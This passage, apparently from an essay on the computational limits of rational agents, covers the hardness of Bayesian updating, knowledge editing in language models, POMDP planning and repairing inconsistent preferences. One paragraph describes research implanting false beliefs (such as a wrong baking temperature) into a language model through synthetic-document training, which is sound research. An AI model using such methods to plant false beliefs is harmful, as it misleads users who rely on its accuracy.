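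Multiplying that probability by 2ⁿ gives the number of assignments that make every clause true, so exact updating is at least as hard as counting solutions. Roth (1993) showed in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* that counting is intractable even for Horn clauses and for clauses with no negations. Clauses with no negations, such as "p or q" and "q or r", are always consistent, since making every sentence true satisfies them all, but no fast method is known for counting the assignments that satisfy a long list of them. An agent's credences can therefore be hard to update even when its beliefs are easy to check for consistency.

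### Approximate updating

Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that computing approximate credences is also NP-hard, whether they must be within a fixed distance of the right answer or within a fixed factor of it. The fixed-factor case follows directly from Cooper's encoding, because such an approximation is 0 when the true probability is 0 and positive otherwise.

Suppose the agent can compute conditional credences to within a fixed distance of less than 0.5 from their true values. It first estimates the probability of the first basic sentence, given that all the clauses are true. If the estimate is above 0.5, the true value is above 0, so some solution makes the sentence true. Otherwise the true value is below 1, so some solution makes it false. The agent assigns the sentence that truth value and keeps it fixed while moving on to the next. It ends with a full assignment, which solves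 the SAT problem if a solution exists. Even a very rough approximation is therefore enough to solve SAT.

Random sampling runs into the same difficulty. An agent can generate worlds from the network, discard those that contradict the evidence and count the rest. If the prior probability of the evidence is 10⁻¹⁵, the agent has to generate about 10¹⁵ worlds to keep one. Dagum and Luby's proof also covers randomized methods, under a slightly stronger assumption than P≠NP.

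Exact updating can be easy if the network has the right shape. If there is at most one path between any two nodes, ignoring the direction of the arrows, the agent can update in polynomial time by passing messages along the arrows. More generally, when treewidth is bounded, the time is linear in the size of the network, as Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag note in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*. Treewidth is measured here after linking all the parents of each node to one another. They mainly prove that small treewidth is also necessary for any method that is fast on all networks of a given shape. The proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is widely believed but unproven. If the hypothesis is false, the proof does not rule out fast methods for other shapes.

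In *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* (2011), Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij argue that appealing to approximation is not enough to defend Bayesian models of the mind against the charge of intractability. Cognitive scientists who use these models often give this defense. The paper's example is finding the most probable explanation, the combination of hypotheses with the highest probability given the evidence. This is NP-hard, and so is finding a combination whose probability is close to the highest. For any threshold between 0 and 1, it is also NP-hard to find a combination with at least that probability.

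Approximation algorithms often run fast and give good answers, but Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij say this happens only on inputs for which the problem is tractable. A theory of the mind should therefore state which inputs those are, for instance by limiting treewidth. If the inputs are restricted in this way, the mind may not need to approximate at all.

Dagum and Luby (1997) found a fast randomized approximation for networks without extreme probabilities, where changing the values of a node's parents never changes its probability by more than a moderate factor. Huggins attributes the difficulty of inference to near-certainty, since encoding a SAT problem takes probabilities close to 0 and 1. Exact updating is still hard on some networks without extreme probabilities, so approximation saves work there. However, the amount of evidence must be limited, because many weak observations can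 together rule out a world almost as firmly as one decisive observation. The result supports Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij's demand for a stated restriction, but not the idea that the restriction makes approximation unnecessary. In *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, Kwisthout (2016) studied which restrictions make approximation tractable.

An agent can also use whatever method usually works on the problems it meets, even if the method comes with no guarantee. That may be sensible, but the agent then has no bound on how far its credences are from the correct ones, and credences it approximates separately may be incoherent with one another.

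### Changing one fact in a language model

A large language model stores what it has learned in billions of numerical weights, with no list of beliefs and no record of which beliefs depend on which. Engineers can correct a fact by changing some of the weights (knowledge editing) or by training the model further on the new fact (fine-tuning). Neither method includes a step that looks for other beliefs that should change as a result.

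*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) compared an edited model with an exact Bayesian reasoner. The researchers trained a model on sentences about an invented world where, for example, a person's education makes some occupations more likely, then edited single facts in the model. The edited model gave the new fact 100% of the time, but when the edit should also have changed the answer to a related question, it answered that question correctly only 1% of the time. The model had only 83 million parameters, so the result is weak evidence about larger models.

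Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern, though less extreme, in larger models. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, they taught new facts from biomedicine and academic publishing to six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The models recalled 97% to 99.8% of the facts but answered only 5% to 18% of questions that required chaining two facts, such as which drug targets the gene expressed in a given tissue. The gap between recalling facts and chaining them did not close in the larger models.

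Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, measured how much of the gap between recalling an edited fact and applying it comes from the editing. For example, a model taught that a person is now a citizen of Japan could name the country but often not its head of state. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters recalled 97% to 100% of edited facts, but answered only about 30% of questions about their consequences when they did not write out intermediate steps. The unedited models scored 51% to 54% on the equivalent questions about the original facts, so they missed about half the consequences of what they knew even without an edit.

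Researchers disagree about the cause. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) treats updating as a reasoning problem and trains models on questions that use the new fact as an intermediate step. Shi argues that the reasoning is intact and that fine-tuning puts the fact in the wrong place. A model processes text in a sequence of layers. Fine-tuning mainly changes the late layers, which produce the answer, but the second reasoning step takes the country from the middle layers, which still hold the old one. When Shi inserted the model's own representation of the new country into the middle layers and changed nothing else, one model's accuracy rose from 21–28% to about 55%. Training that puts the fact directly into those layers raised scores on the three models to 62–71%, while an existing method based on reasoning exercises did no better than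 plain fine-tuning. This is good evidence for Shi's diagnosis, at least when the new fact concerns something the model already knows about.

Edits also violate the requirement to give up as little as possible. After plain fine-tuning on one fact, Shi's models correctly answered only 26% to 42% of the questions they had previously got right about the same relation for other people or things. Shi's method raised this to between 46% and 66%. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) attributes some of this damage to entanglement, which means that the model represents different facts in overlapping ways, so changing one fact can change a logically unrelated one.

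*Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues, 2026) generated questions about consequences automatically and found a gap of up to 24% between performance on edited facts and on their consequences. This evidence is weaker, partly because it comes from GPT-2 models, which are old and small and often failed to give even the edited fact. Some of the rules are also only tendencies, such as the rule that spouses share a citizenship, so a model that changes one spouse's citizenship but not the other's may be right.

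Putting new information in the prompt avoids changing the weights, but models may still revise their answers badly. *DeltaLogic* (2026) changed one premise of a logic problem and asked the question again. Some small models kept the old answer, others switched to saying the answer was uncertain, and others revised mostly correctly but with some errors. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models update on evidence in the prompt more consistently with Bayes' theorem.

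More thorough training can spread a new fact further. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in a 70-billion-parameter model. One was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. When they trained the model on articles, textbooks and other documents written as if the claim were true, it usually applied the claim in related tasks, such as writing code for an oven, and defended it when challenged. Direct edits to the weights did much worse. Training on documents worked less reliably for claims that contradicted basic science. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text.

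This method takes a lot of computation. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 synthetic documents for each claim, plus 40,000 ordinary web pages to keep the model from mentioning the claim in unrelated conversations. The weight edits that *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* surveys often take no more than 20 to 40 training steps. The paper points out that comparisons of editing methods do not control for computation, so a method can look better because it uses more of it to make the model's beliefs consistent.

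## Finding the plan with the highest expected utility

An agent whose credences are coherent and up to date still has to choose the option with the highest expected utility. In the umbrella example, this took one short sum for each of the two options. When one choice leads to another, each option is a whole plan, which specifies an action for each observation the agent might make along the way. The number of plans grows so fast with the number of choices that an agent may be unable to find the best one even if it knows every probability and utility exactly.

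### Markov decision processes

The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for taking each action in each state. These probabilities and rewards depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The agent sees the state before it acts and tries to maximize its expected total reward over some number of steps, called the horizon. A policy is a rule for choosing actions.

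An agent can find the best policy by working backwards. With one step left, it picks the action with the highest reward in each state. With two steps left, it adds each action's immediate reward to the expected value of the next state, using the state values it has just computed, and picks the action with the highest total. It repeats this for each earlier step until it reaches the start. With 100 states, two actions and six steps, this takes about 120,000 multiplications.

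In a partially observed Markov decision process, or POMDP, the agent does not see the state, but it gets an observation after each action, such as a sensor reading. It uses this to update its credences in the possible states, which make up its belief state. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) give the example of a robot in a row of four squares, where the third is the goal and the other three look alike. The robot moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.9 and in the opposite direction otherwise, and it stays put if the way is blocked. It starts with credence 1/3 in each of the other three squares. If it moves east and does not find the goal, its credences in the first, second and fourth squares become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After another move east without success, they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74.

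The belief state contains everything in the robot's past that matters for its next choice. A POMDP is therefore an MDP whose states are belief states. There are infinitely many belief states, so the robot cannot work backwards through a list of them.

### Counting plans

A plan for a POMDP is a tree, with an action at the root and a branch for each observation that might follow. With two actions and two observations, there are two one-step plans. A two-step plan consists of a first action and a one-step plan for each observation, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 of them. Each further step squares the number of plans and doubles the result, giving 128 plans for three steps, 32,768 for four, 2³¹ (about 2 billion) for five and 2⁶³ (about 9 billion billion) for six. A machine that evaluates a billion plans a second would need about two seconds for the five-step plans and about 292 years for the six-step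 ones.

If the agent knows which belief state it will start from, it does not have to go through all these trees. Its choice after one history of actions and observations has no effect on what is best after another, so it can choose separately for each history, starting with the longest. It makes only 341 choices in the five-step problem and 1,365 in the six-step one. But the number of choices also grows exponentially, and at a billion choices a second, a 30-step problem would take about 12 years.

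An agent that wants a plan ready for every possible belief state has to compare whole trees. With two states, a tree's expected reward plotted against the credence in one state is a straight line. The best achievable reward at each credence is given by the highest line there, so the agent can discard any tree whose line is never the highest. In principle every tree could be the best for some belief state, but Kaelbling and colleagues report that this seems to be rare.

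### From polynomial time to undecidable

The table lists the main kinds of planning problem from easiest to hardest.

| Problem | Complexity | Polynomial-time method |
|---|---|---|
| Fully observed, states listed | P-complete | Yes |
| Partially observed, states listed, limited horizon | PSPACE-complete | None unless P equals PSPACE |
| Fully observed, states described compactly, very long horizon | Exponential time | Provably none |
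| Several agents with separate observations, limited horizon | NEXP-complete | Provably none |
| Partially observed, unlimited horizon | Undecidable | No algorithm of any kind |

*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proves the results in the top two rows. The fully observed problem is among the hardest in P, so dividing the work among many processors probably would not speed it up much. The partially observed problem needs only a polynomial amount of memory because the agent can explore the tree of histories one branch at a time and forget each branch afterward. However, the agent may still have to visit exponentially many branches.

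Few real problems come with a list of states. The states are often combinations of yes-or-no features, much like possible worlds, so a method that is polynomial in the number of states is exponential in the number of features. Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues (2000), in *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems*, note that for some very compact descriptions of a problem, no method can compute the best policy in polynomial time. Unlike most of the hardness results for checking beliefs, this result does not assume that P differs from NP. It relies on a proof that some problems solvable in exponential time cannot be solved in polynomial time.

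*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) shows that planning is NEXP-complete for two or more agents that share a goal but have separate observations, such as two robots pushing a box. NEXP is like NP, except that a solution may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check.

The proof translates a tiling puzzle into a planning problem. The puzzle is to decide whether an n × n grid can be filled using a given set of tile types, with rules for which types can go side by side or one above the other, and a fixed type for the corner square. The puzzle is short to write down even when the grid is huge. A value of n just over a million takes 21 binary digits, but the grid has about a trillion squares.

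In the planning problem, the environment picks two squares at random and shows one to each agent, a digit at a time. Each agent then names a tile for its own square without knowing the other's. The agents lose a point if they name different tiles for the same square, if the tile for the corner is wrong, or if their squares are neighbours and the tiles do not fit. To avoid ever losing a point, both agents must choose the same tile for any given square, and these tiles must fit together. A plan with an expected reward of zero therefore exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The planning problem is also short to write down, because the environment only has to track whether the two squares are identical, adjacent or in the corner, not their positions.

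A single agent that saw both squares could name two tiles that suit that pair without solving the whole puzzle. Agents with separate observations also can't choose an action for each history independently, because one agent's best action depends on what the other will do after observations the first cannot see. Bernstein and colleagues conclude that any method will most likely take doubly exponential time in the worst case. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the jump from PSPACE to NEXP to the lack of a common belief state, and notes that agents who share all their observations face only the single-agent problem. Sharing takes time, though, and the two robots cannot push the box while they are exchanging messages.

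*On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) proved that partially observed planning is undecidable when there is no limit on the number of steps. This holds even when the agent observes nothing. A plan is then a list of actions, and the problem is to decide whether any list reaches the goal with a probability above some threshold. The agent can calculate the probability for any given list, but no algorithm can determine in every case when to stop trying longer ones. According to *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), no algorithm can always estimate the highest achievable probability of reaching a goal, even to within 1/3.

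Discounting makes approximation possible. An agent that discounts geometrically multiplies a reward n steps away by γⁿ, where γ is a number below 1. If γ is 0.9 and no reward is above 1, everything after the first 100 steps adds less than 0.0003 to the value of a plan. The agent can ignore those later steps, but it still has to plan the first 100. Madani and colleagues showed that, even with discounting, the exact question of whether some plan is worth more than a given amount is undecidable.

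As with checking credences, special structure can make the problem easier. Fijalkow and colleagues found an algorithm that approximates the probability of reaching a goal, without discounting, for problems where an agent that knows the state can never lose track of it afterwards. One example is a game in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors, and the agent can listen as often as it likes before opening one. The algorithm always finishes, but not necessarily quickly. *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (2026) covers a different class, where the agent is certain to learn the exact state eventually. For this class, approximating the best long-run average reward is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time.

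### What approximate planners do

Point-based planners find good plans for a sample of belief states and, in any other belief state, use whichever of these plans is best there. Fijalkow and colleagues note that the bound on the error depends on how densely the sample covers the possible belief states. Another successful method, heuristic search value iteration, keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value of the best plan and searches until the gap between them is small enough. Both guarantees rely on discounting future rewards.

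Other planners limit the policy itself. *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies* (Meuleau, Kim and colleagues, 2013) considers only policies that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can carry out, because the best unrestricted policy may be infinitely large. Finding the best such policy is also intractable, though further restrictions make it much easier. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* reaches a similar conclusion for limited horizons, placing the search for the best small policy between NP and PSPACE.

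Chess programs use a third approach. They search a limited number of moves ahead, estimate the value of the positions they reach, make one move and then search again from the new position. This keeps the search tree small, but each search looks one move further into the game than the last, so the program can switch to a different plan even when the opponent replies as predicted.

### How replanning leads to inconsistent choices

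*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives an example where this goes as badly as possible. An agent can collect a reward once, and the reward grows while it waits, from 1/2 at the first step to 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. The agent considers only the current step and the next one. At the first step, it compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step and waits. At the second, it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits again. At every step it plans to collect the reward at the next one, so it never collects anything.

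An agent that considers all future steps and discounts them with γ = 0.9 does better. Discounted to the first step, the first four rewards are worth 0.5, 0.6, 0.6075 and 0.5832, and the values keep falling after that. The agent therefore plans to collect at the third step, and collecting is still its best option when it gets there.

Lattimore and Hutter proved that an agent is sure to keep to its plans in every environment exactly when the relative weights it gives to future dates never change. They do change with a two-step horizon, because on Monday the agent gives Wednesday no weight, and on Tuesday it gives Wednesday as much weight as Tuesday. If the weights depend only on how far away a reward is, only geometric discounting meets the condition. A fixed lifetime also meets it, since the agent counts all rewards up to a set date equally and ignores the rest. Small changes in the relative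 weights, such as those caused by rounding errors, do little damage because the size of the changes limits the loss.

Serious inconsistency seems to be rare in game-playing programs, and Lattimore and Hutter suggest that this is because few games have rewards like those in the example. Consistency over time also doesn't guarantee a good plan. Hutter (2006) points out in *General Discounting versus Average Reward* that an agent with γ = 0.95 effectively plans only 10 to 20 steps ahead. Such an agent is consistent but will do badly at any task that requires looking further ahead.

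### Poor planning and incoherent preferences

The agent that never collects its reward may have coherent preferences. It may care equally about all future rewards and prefer 3/4 to 2/3 and 2/3 to 1/2, but be able to search only two steps ahead. Another agent might search without limit but care only about the next two steps. The two make the same choices, although only the second has preferences that change over time. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) attributes such reversals to "bad planning", because the agent wrongly predicts its own later actions. If it knew it would wait again at the next step, it would take the reward now.

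An agent can plan poorly without being inconsistent. If the agent made its two-step plan once and stuck to it, it would collect 2/3 at the second step and never reverse a decision. More generally, any fixed pattern of behaviour maximizes some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to exactly that behaviour and 0 to everything else. Waiting forever is a mistake only if the agent values the reward. An observer must therefore assume something about what the agent values before calling its choices incoherent.

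An agent that fails to find the best plan looks most like one with incoherent preferences when it keeps recalculating and its estimates depend on where it is. Suppose a robot at a junction estimates from straight-line distance that the goal is four steps away on the left and six on the right. It goes left, and after one step it sees a wall blocking the way. The goal is now seven steps away, one back to the junction and six to the right, so it turns around. If it hasn't recorded the wall, it again estimates four steps on the left when it reaches the junction, and goes left. Each round trip wastes two steps and leaves the robot where it began, just as each round of swaps cost Gustafsson's job candidate $60. The robot's goal never changes, and recording the wall would be enough to stop the loop.

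One way to tell the cases apart is to give the agent more time or memory. The robot would then stop going in circles, and the agent with the growing reward would look further ahead and collect it. More computation would not help the job candidate, who has only three contracts to compare and ranks them in a cycle.

Sometimes finding the best option requires mathematics that the agent can't compute. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) imagine a choice between a sure payoff of 0.6 and an option that pays the value, 0 or 1, of the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π. Standard decision theory requires the agent to work out the digit, which is probably impossible in practice. Treating the digit as a fair coin toss and taking the 0.6 seems reasonable, even though a credence of 0.5 in a mathematical truth violates the probability axioms. Oesterheld and colleagues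 propose judging such an agent by what it learns over many decisions. It should keep testing any efficiently computable strategy whose forecast reward is higher than the agent expects to get, and follow those that earn at least as much as forecast. They prove that such an agent avoids Dutch books in the long run. However, the theory covers only the immediate reward of each decision, so it does not solve planning ahead.

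An agent can also stop calculating because the answer is not worth the effort. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, describe someone who wins $1,000 for correctly saying whether a number is prime, loses $1,000 for a wrong answer and gets $1 for passing. Many people would pass unless the number was easy. In another example, an agent loses a little utility for each piece of evidence it reads, so it stops once reading more would lose more utility than it is likely to gain. Two agents with slightly different starting beliefs can then read the same evidence in the same order and reach opposite conclusions, because one stops before the evidence starts to favor the other side. An observer who ignored the utility lost by reading would call this a bias, but each agent is maximizing expected utility with that loss included. The economist Modibo Camara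 has studied the possibility that an agent limited to tractable choices does better by giving up expected utility maximization. Theories of bounded optimality replace the search for the best plan with a search for the best program the agent can run.

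## Detecting and repairing inconsistent preferences

An agent that cannot find its best plan may still be able to check quickly whether its preferences contain a cycle. Suppose each option is a point and each preference is an arrow from the better option to the worse one. The preferences fit a single ranking from best to worst exactly when the arrows form no cycle. Finding a cycle takes little computation, but removing all cycles with as few changes as possible can take far more.

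### Finding a cycle

Consider an agent with four options that prefers A to B, B to C, A to C, C to D, D to A, and D to B. To look for a cycle, the agent repeatedly sets aside an option that no remaining option beats. If it can set them all aside, the order in which it did so is a consistent ranking. Here it cannot set aside any, because D beats A and B, A beats C, and C beats D. When the agent gets stuck like this, it can start at any remaining option and keep moving to one that beats it until it returns to an option it has already visited. Starting from A, it moves to D, then to C, then back to A, which reveals the cycle of preferring A to C, C to D, and D to A.

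The agent handles each arrow only once, so the time is linear in the number of arrows. A machine that performs a billion steps a second can check all 499,500 pairs of a thousand options in a few milliseconds.

If the agent has compared every pair, it can also count how many others each option beats. In a consistent ranking of four options, these counts are 3, 2, 1 and 0. In the example they are 2 for A, 1 for B, 1 for C and 2 for D, so there must be a cycle.

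### The smallest repair

A feedback arc set is a set of arrows whose removal leaves no cycle. The size of the smallest such set, the minimum feedback arc set, is also the fewest preferences the agent has to reverse to remove every cycle. If the agent deletes a minimum set, the remaining arrows all point down in some ranking. Each deleted arrow must point up in that ranking, because otherwise the agent could have kept it. Reversing the deleted arrows therefore makes every arrow point down.

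The example has three cycles. One runs through all four options, one through A, C and D, and one through B, C and D. All three contain the preference for C over D, so reversing it removes every cycle and gives the ranking D, A, B, C. An agent that breaks cycles as it finds them may change more than it needs to. If it finds the four-option cycle first and reverses the preference for D over A, the cycle through B, C and D remains. Reversing the preference for D over B then gives the ranking A, B, C, D after two changes instead of one.

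The repair with the fewest changes is not always the best one. Suppose the agent is three times as sure that it prefers C to D as it is of any other preference. It should then weight each arrow by its confidence and minimize the total weight of the arrows it reverses. Reversing the preference for C over D has a weight of 3, while the rankings A, B, C, D; A, C, D, B; and C, D, A, B each reverse a total weight of 2. The arrows give no basis for choosing among these three rankings.

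Richard Karp proved in 1972 that finding a minimum feedback arc set is NP-hard, as *Sorting Noisy Data with Partial Information* (Makarychev, Makarychev and Vijayaraghavan, 2013) recounts. It remains NP-hard when the agent has compared every pair. Four options have 24 rankings, but 20 have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. A faster method than trying them all is to find the best ranking of each subset of the options, starting with the smallest. For each subset, the agent only has to decide which option to put last, because it already knows the best ranking of the others. There are about a million subsets for 20 options, but about 10¹⁵ for 50.

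An agent never has to reverse more than half of its preferences to make them coherent, because if a ranking contradicts more than half of them, the opposite ranking contradicts fewer than half. Fox, Himwich and Mani (2022) explain in *Extremal Results on Feedback Arc Sets in Digraphs* that this bound is nearly tight for an agent that decides every comparison by tossing a coin. With m comparisons, the smallest repair, meaning the fewest reversals needed, is below m/2 by an amount proportional to m³ᐟ⁴, which becomes a negligible share of m as m grows. They also prove a converse for agents that have compared a fixed share of all pairs. If the smallest repair is close to half the preferences, the preferences look random, in the sense that between any two large groups of options, about as many preferences favor one group as the other. The size of the smallest repair is therefore a natural measure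 of incoherence, but it is hard to compute.

### Combining several rankings

An organisation may have to combine its members' rankings, and a person may have to combine rankings by price, quality and convenience. Combining them can produce a cycle even if each ranking is consistent. If three judges rank candidates A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, then two judges prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

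A Kemeny ranking is an order with the fewest total disagreements with the given rankings. A disagreement is a pair of options that the order and one of the given rankings put in opposite order. The order A, B, C has no disagreements with the first judge and two with each of the others, for a total of four. The other two judges' rankings also have a total of four, and the remaining three possible orders have five, so this example has three Kemeny rankings.

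Finding a Kemeny ranking is a weighted feedback arc set problem. Each pair of options has an arrow in each direction, weighted by the number of judges who agree with it. John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proved in 1989 that the problem is NP-hard, and Cynthia Dwork and her colleagues showed in 2001 that it is NP-hard even with four rankings. With two rankings it is trivial. Wherever the two order a pair differently, any ranking must disagree with one of them, so either one is a Kemeny ranking. An agent with four criteria, each consistent on its own, can therefore face an intractable problem if it has enough options to rank.

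### Fast repairs when every pair has a comparison

An agent that has compared every pair of options can avoid most of this computation if it accepts more changes than necessary. Nir Ailon, Moses Charikar and Alantha Newman published a simple method for doing this in 2005. The agent picks a random option as the pivot, ranks the options it prefers above the pivot and the rest below, and then repeats this within each group until every group has only one option.

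In the four-option example, choosing A as the first pivot puts D above it and B and C below, which gives the ranking D, A, B, C. Choosing B gives the same ranking, which reverses one preference. Choosing C gives A, B, C, D, and choosing D gives C, D, A, B. Each of these rankings reverses two preferences. The method therefore makes 1.5 reversals on average, while the minimum is 1.

Ailon, Charikar and Newman proved that the average is at most three times the minimum. Their method reverses an arrow only when the arrow's two ends form a cycle of three with the pivot, and every ranking has to reverse at least one arrow in such a cycle. The best ranking may break many cycles by reversing a single arrow, as it does in the example. A random pivot may not reverse that arrow, but each option in a cycle of three is equally likely to be the pivot that breaks it, so the method cannot consistently reverse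 the wrong arrow. For Kemeny rankings the factor is two, and it drops to 11/7 if the agent also picks one of the given rankings at random and keeps the better of the two results.

With 1,000 options and nearly consistent preferences, the random pivot needs about 11,000 comparisons on average. Confirming that there is no cycle requires checking almost all of the 499,500 pairs, because any pair the agent skips could complete a cycle. The agent can therefore repair its preferences with less work than checking them for cycles would take, as long as it does not require the smallest possible repair.

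In 2007, Claire Kenyon-Mathieu and Warren Schudy found a method that gets as close to the minimum number of reversals as the agent likes. For any fixed margin, such as 1% more reversals than necessary, it runs in polynomial time, although the time rises steeply as the margin shrinks. The method also works for Kemeny rankings. Having a comparison for every pair of options helps because an option far from its proper place conflicts with many preferences at once.

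The agent could also drop options instead of preferences. The smallest set of options whose removal leaves no cycle is the minimum feedback vertex set. In the example, dropping either C or D is enough. When the agent has compared every pair, if there is any cycle, there is a cycle of three options. The agent can look for a cycle of three, drop all three options, and repeat until no cycles remain. The best solution must drop at least one of each three, so this method drops at most three times as many options as necessary. *A Deterministic (2+ε)-Approximation for Weighted Feedback Vertex Set in Tournaments* (2026) reduces the factor to just over two, even when some options matter more than others.

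### When some comparisons are missing

Few agents have compared every pair of their options. The guarantees above no longer hold when comparisons are missing, and *Beating the Random Ordering is Hard* (Guruswami, Manokaran and Raghavendra, 2008) gives strong evidence that no similar guarantees can replace them.

Guruswami and colleagues showed that even when some ranking agrees with 99% of an agent's preferences, no polynomial-time method can guarantee finding a ranking that agrees with more than 51% of them. A random ranking agrees with 50% on average. The result assumes that P differs from NP and that the Unique Games Conjecture is true, and it also holds for percentages closer to 100% and 50%, such as 99.9% and 50.1%. Under these assumptions, a polynomial-time method cannot always distinguish preferences that are almost perfectly consistent from preferences that are close to random.

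Therefore, no fast method can stay within a constant factor of the minimum feedback arc set. A method that never reversed more than ten times as many preferences as necessary would reverse at most 10% of them in the first case, so its ranking would agree with at least 90%, well above 51%. The same argument applies to larger factors if the preferences are closer to consistent at the start.

The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns a puzzle about labelling the points of a network. Each link has a rule that pairs every label at one end with exactly one label at the other. If some labelling satisfies every rule, it is easy to find, because guessing the label of one point determines the labels of all the points connected to it. But if even the best labelling breaks a few rules, following the links can spread an error through the whole network. The conjecture is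 that with enough labels, it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles where nearly all the rules can be satisfied at once from puzzles where almost none can.

Guruswami and colleagues turn such a puzzle into a set of preferences. Each point in the puzzle becomes a block of options, one for every string of numbers with one position per label. A good labelling yields a good ranking, which sorts each block by the number in the position for that point's label. The arrows follow the pattern of a network that can be ranked perfectly, but in which sorting the options into a fixed number of tiers gets barely more than half the arrows right, even with half credit for ties. A ranking that does not depend much on any one position does about as badly as a sort into tiers. Any ranking that does clearly better must therefore depend heavily on a few positions in many blocks, and those positions provide labels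 that satisfy a good share of the rules.

*Beating the Random Ordering Is Hard* (Guruswami, Håstad and colleagues, 2011) extended the result to conditions on any fixed number of options, such as "B comes between A and C". A random order satisfies a third of these "between" conditions on average, and under the same assumptions no fast method can guarantee noticeably more.

### The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture

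In October 2026, OpenAI made public an unreleased model's proof of the conjecture. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, notes that the proof comes with a certificate in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The 2008 and 2011 results now require only the assumption that P differs from NP.

According to the catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), OpenAI also proved, without using the conjecture, that the minimum feedback vertex set of a directed network is NP-hard to approximate within any constant factor. *Simple Proof of Hardness of Feedback Vertex Set* (Guruswami and Lee, 2016) reported that the best result at the time that did not rely on the conjecture ruled out only factors below 1.36. Papers from before October 2026 that describe a constant-factor approximation as an open possibility are out of date.

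The direct proof concerns dropping options, but a reduction extends it to dropping preferences. The reduction splits each option X into an entrance and an exit, with an inner arrow from the entrance to the exit. An old arrow from X to Y becomes an arrow from X's exit to Y's entrance. Every cycle that went through X now uses X's inner arrow, so deleting that arrow has the same effect as dropping X. Any cycle that uses an arrow into Y's entrance also uses Y's inner arrow, so deleting the inner arrow breaks all the same cycles. The smallest feedback arc set in the new network is therefore the same size as the smallest feedback vertex set in the old one. A fast method that came within a constant factor of the smallest feedback arc set would do the same for the smallest feedback vertex set, which OpenAI's result rules out.

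This does not conflict with the fast methods for agents that have compared every pair, because the split network has no arrows between entrances and so always has missing comparisons. A different limit applies when every pair has been compared. The catalogue includes OpenAI's proof that vertex cover, the problem of choosing the fewest points that touch every link in a network, is NP-hard to approximate within any factor below two. A known translation extends this limit to dropping options from a complete set of comparisons, so a factor of just over two is close to the best possible.

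When some comparisons are missing, the best general method is still one Paul Seymour published in 1995. It reverses at most the minimum number of preferences times a factor that grows slightly faster than the logarithm of the number of options. Nobody has proved that a fast method can't do better, because the new results rule out only constant factors.

### Few mistakes or random mistakes

The best repair is hard to find only when many preferences conflict. If an agent has compared every pair and only k reversals are necessary, it can find a cycle of three, try reversing each of the three preferences, and repeat the process from each result. Every repair has to reverse at least one of the three, so the agent finds the best repair after at most 3ᵏ attempts, or 59,049 for ten reversals. When comparisons are missing, the shortest cycle can be longer than three, but Guruswami and Lee cite a 2008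 method that is still practical for small repairs. Its running time is polynomial in the number of options but also grows roughly as 4ᵏ × k!, which is about 123,000 for five reversals and about 10³⁰ for 20.

Mistakes are also easier to repair if they are random. Mark Braverman and Elchanan Mossel showed in 2008 that a fast method almost always finds the best ranking when an agent compares every pair and gets each comparison right with the same probability, above one half.

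Makarychev and colleagues allow for missing comparisons. In one of their models, an opponent chooses which comparisons the agent makes, each comparison is reversed at random with a probability below 1/4, and the opponent may then undo some of the reversals. Their method almost always makes the preferences consistent with close to the fewest possible changes. The excess is at most a small percentage of that minimum, plus an allowance for each option that grows faster than the fifth power of the logarithm of the number of options. For 1,000 options, this power is larger than the number of comparisons an option can have, so the guarantee becomes informative only for much larger sets. Still, the result shows that the problem is hard partly because of how the mistakes are arranged.

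Real inconsistencies may not be random, however. In experiments Amos Tversky published in 1969, people's choices between gambles formed predictable cycles. People tended to ignore small differences in the probability of winning and choose the larger prize, but when those differences added up to a large one across several gambles, they chose the gamble more likely to win. Results that assume independent mistakes do not apply to an agent like this.

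### Preferences revealed by purchases

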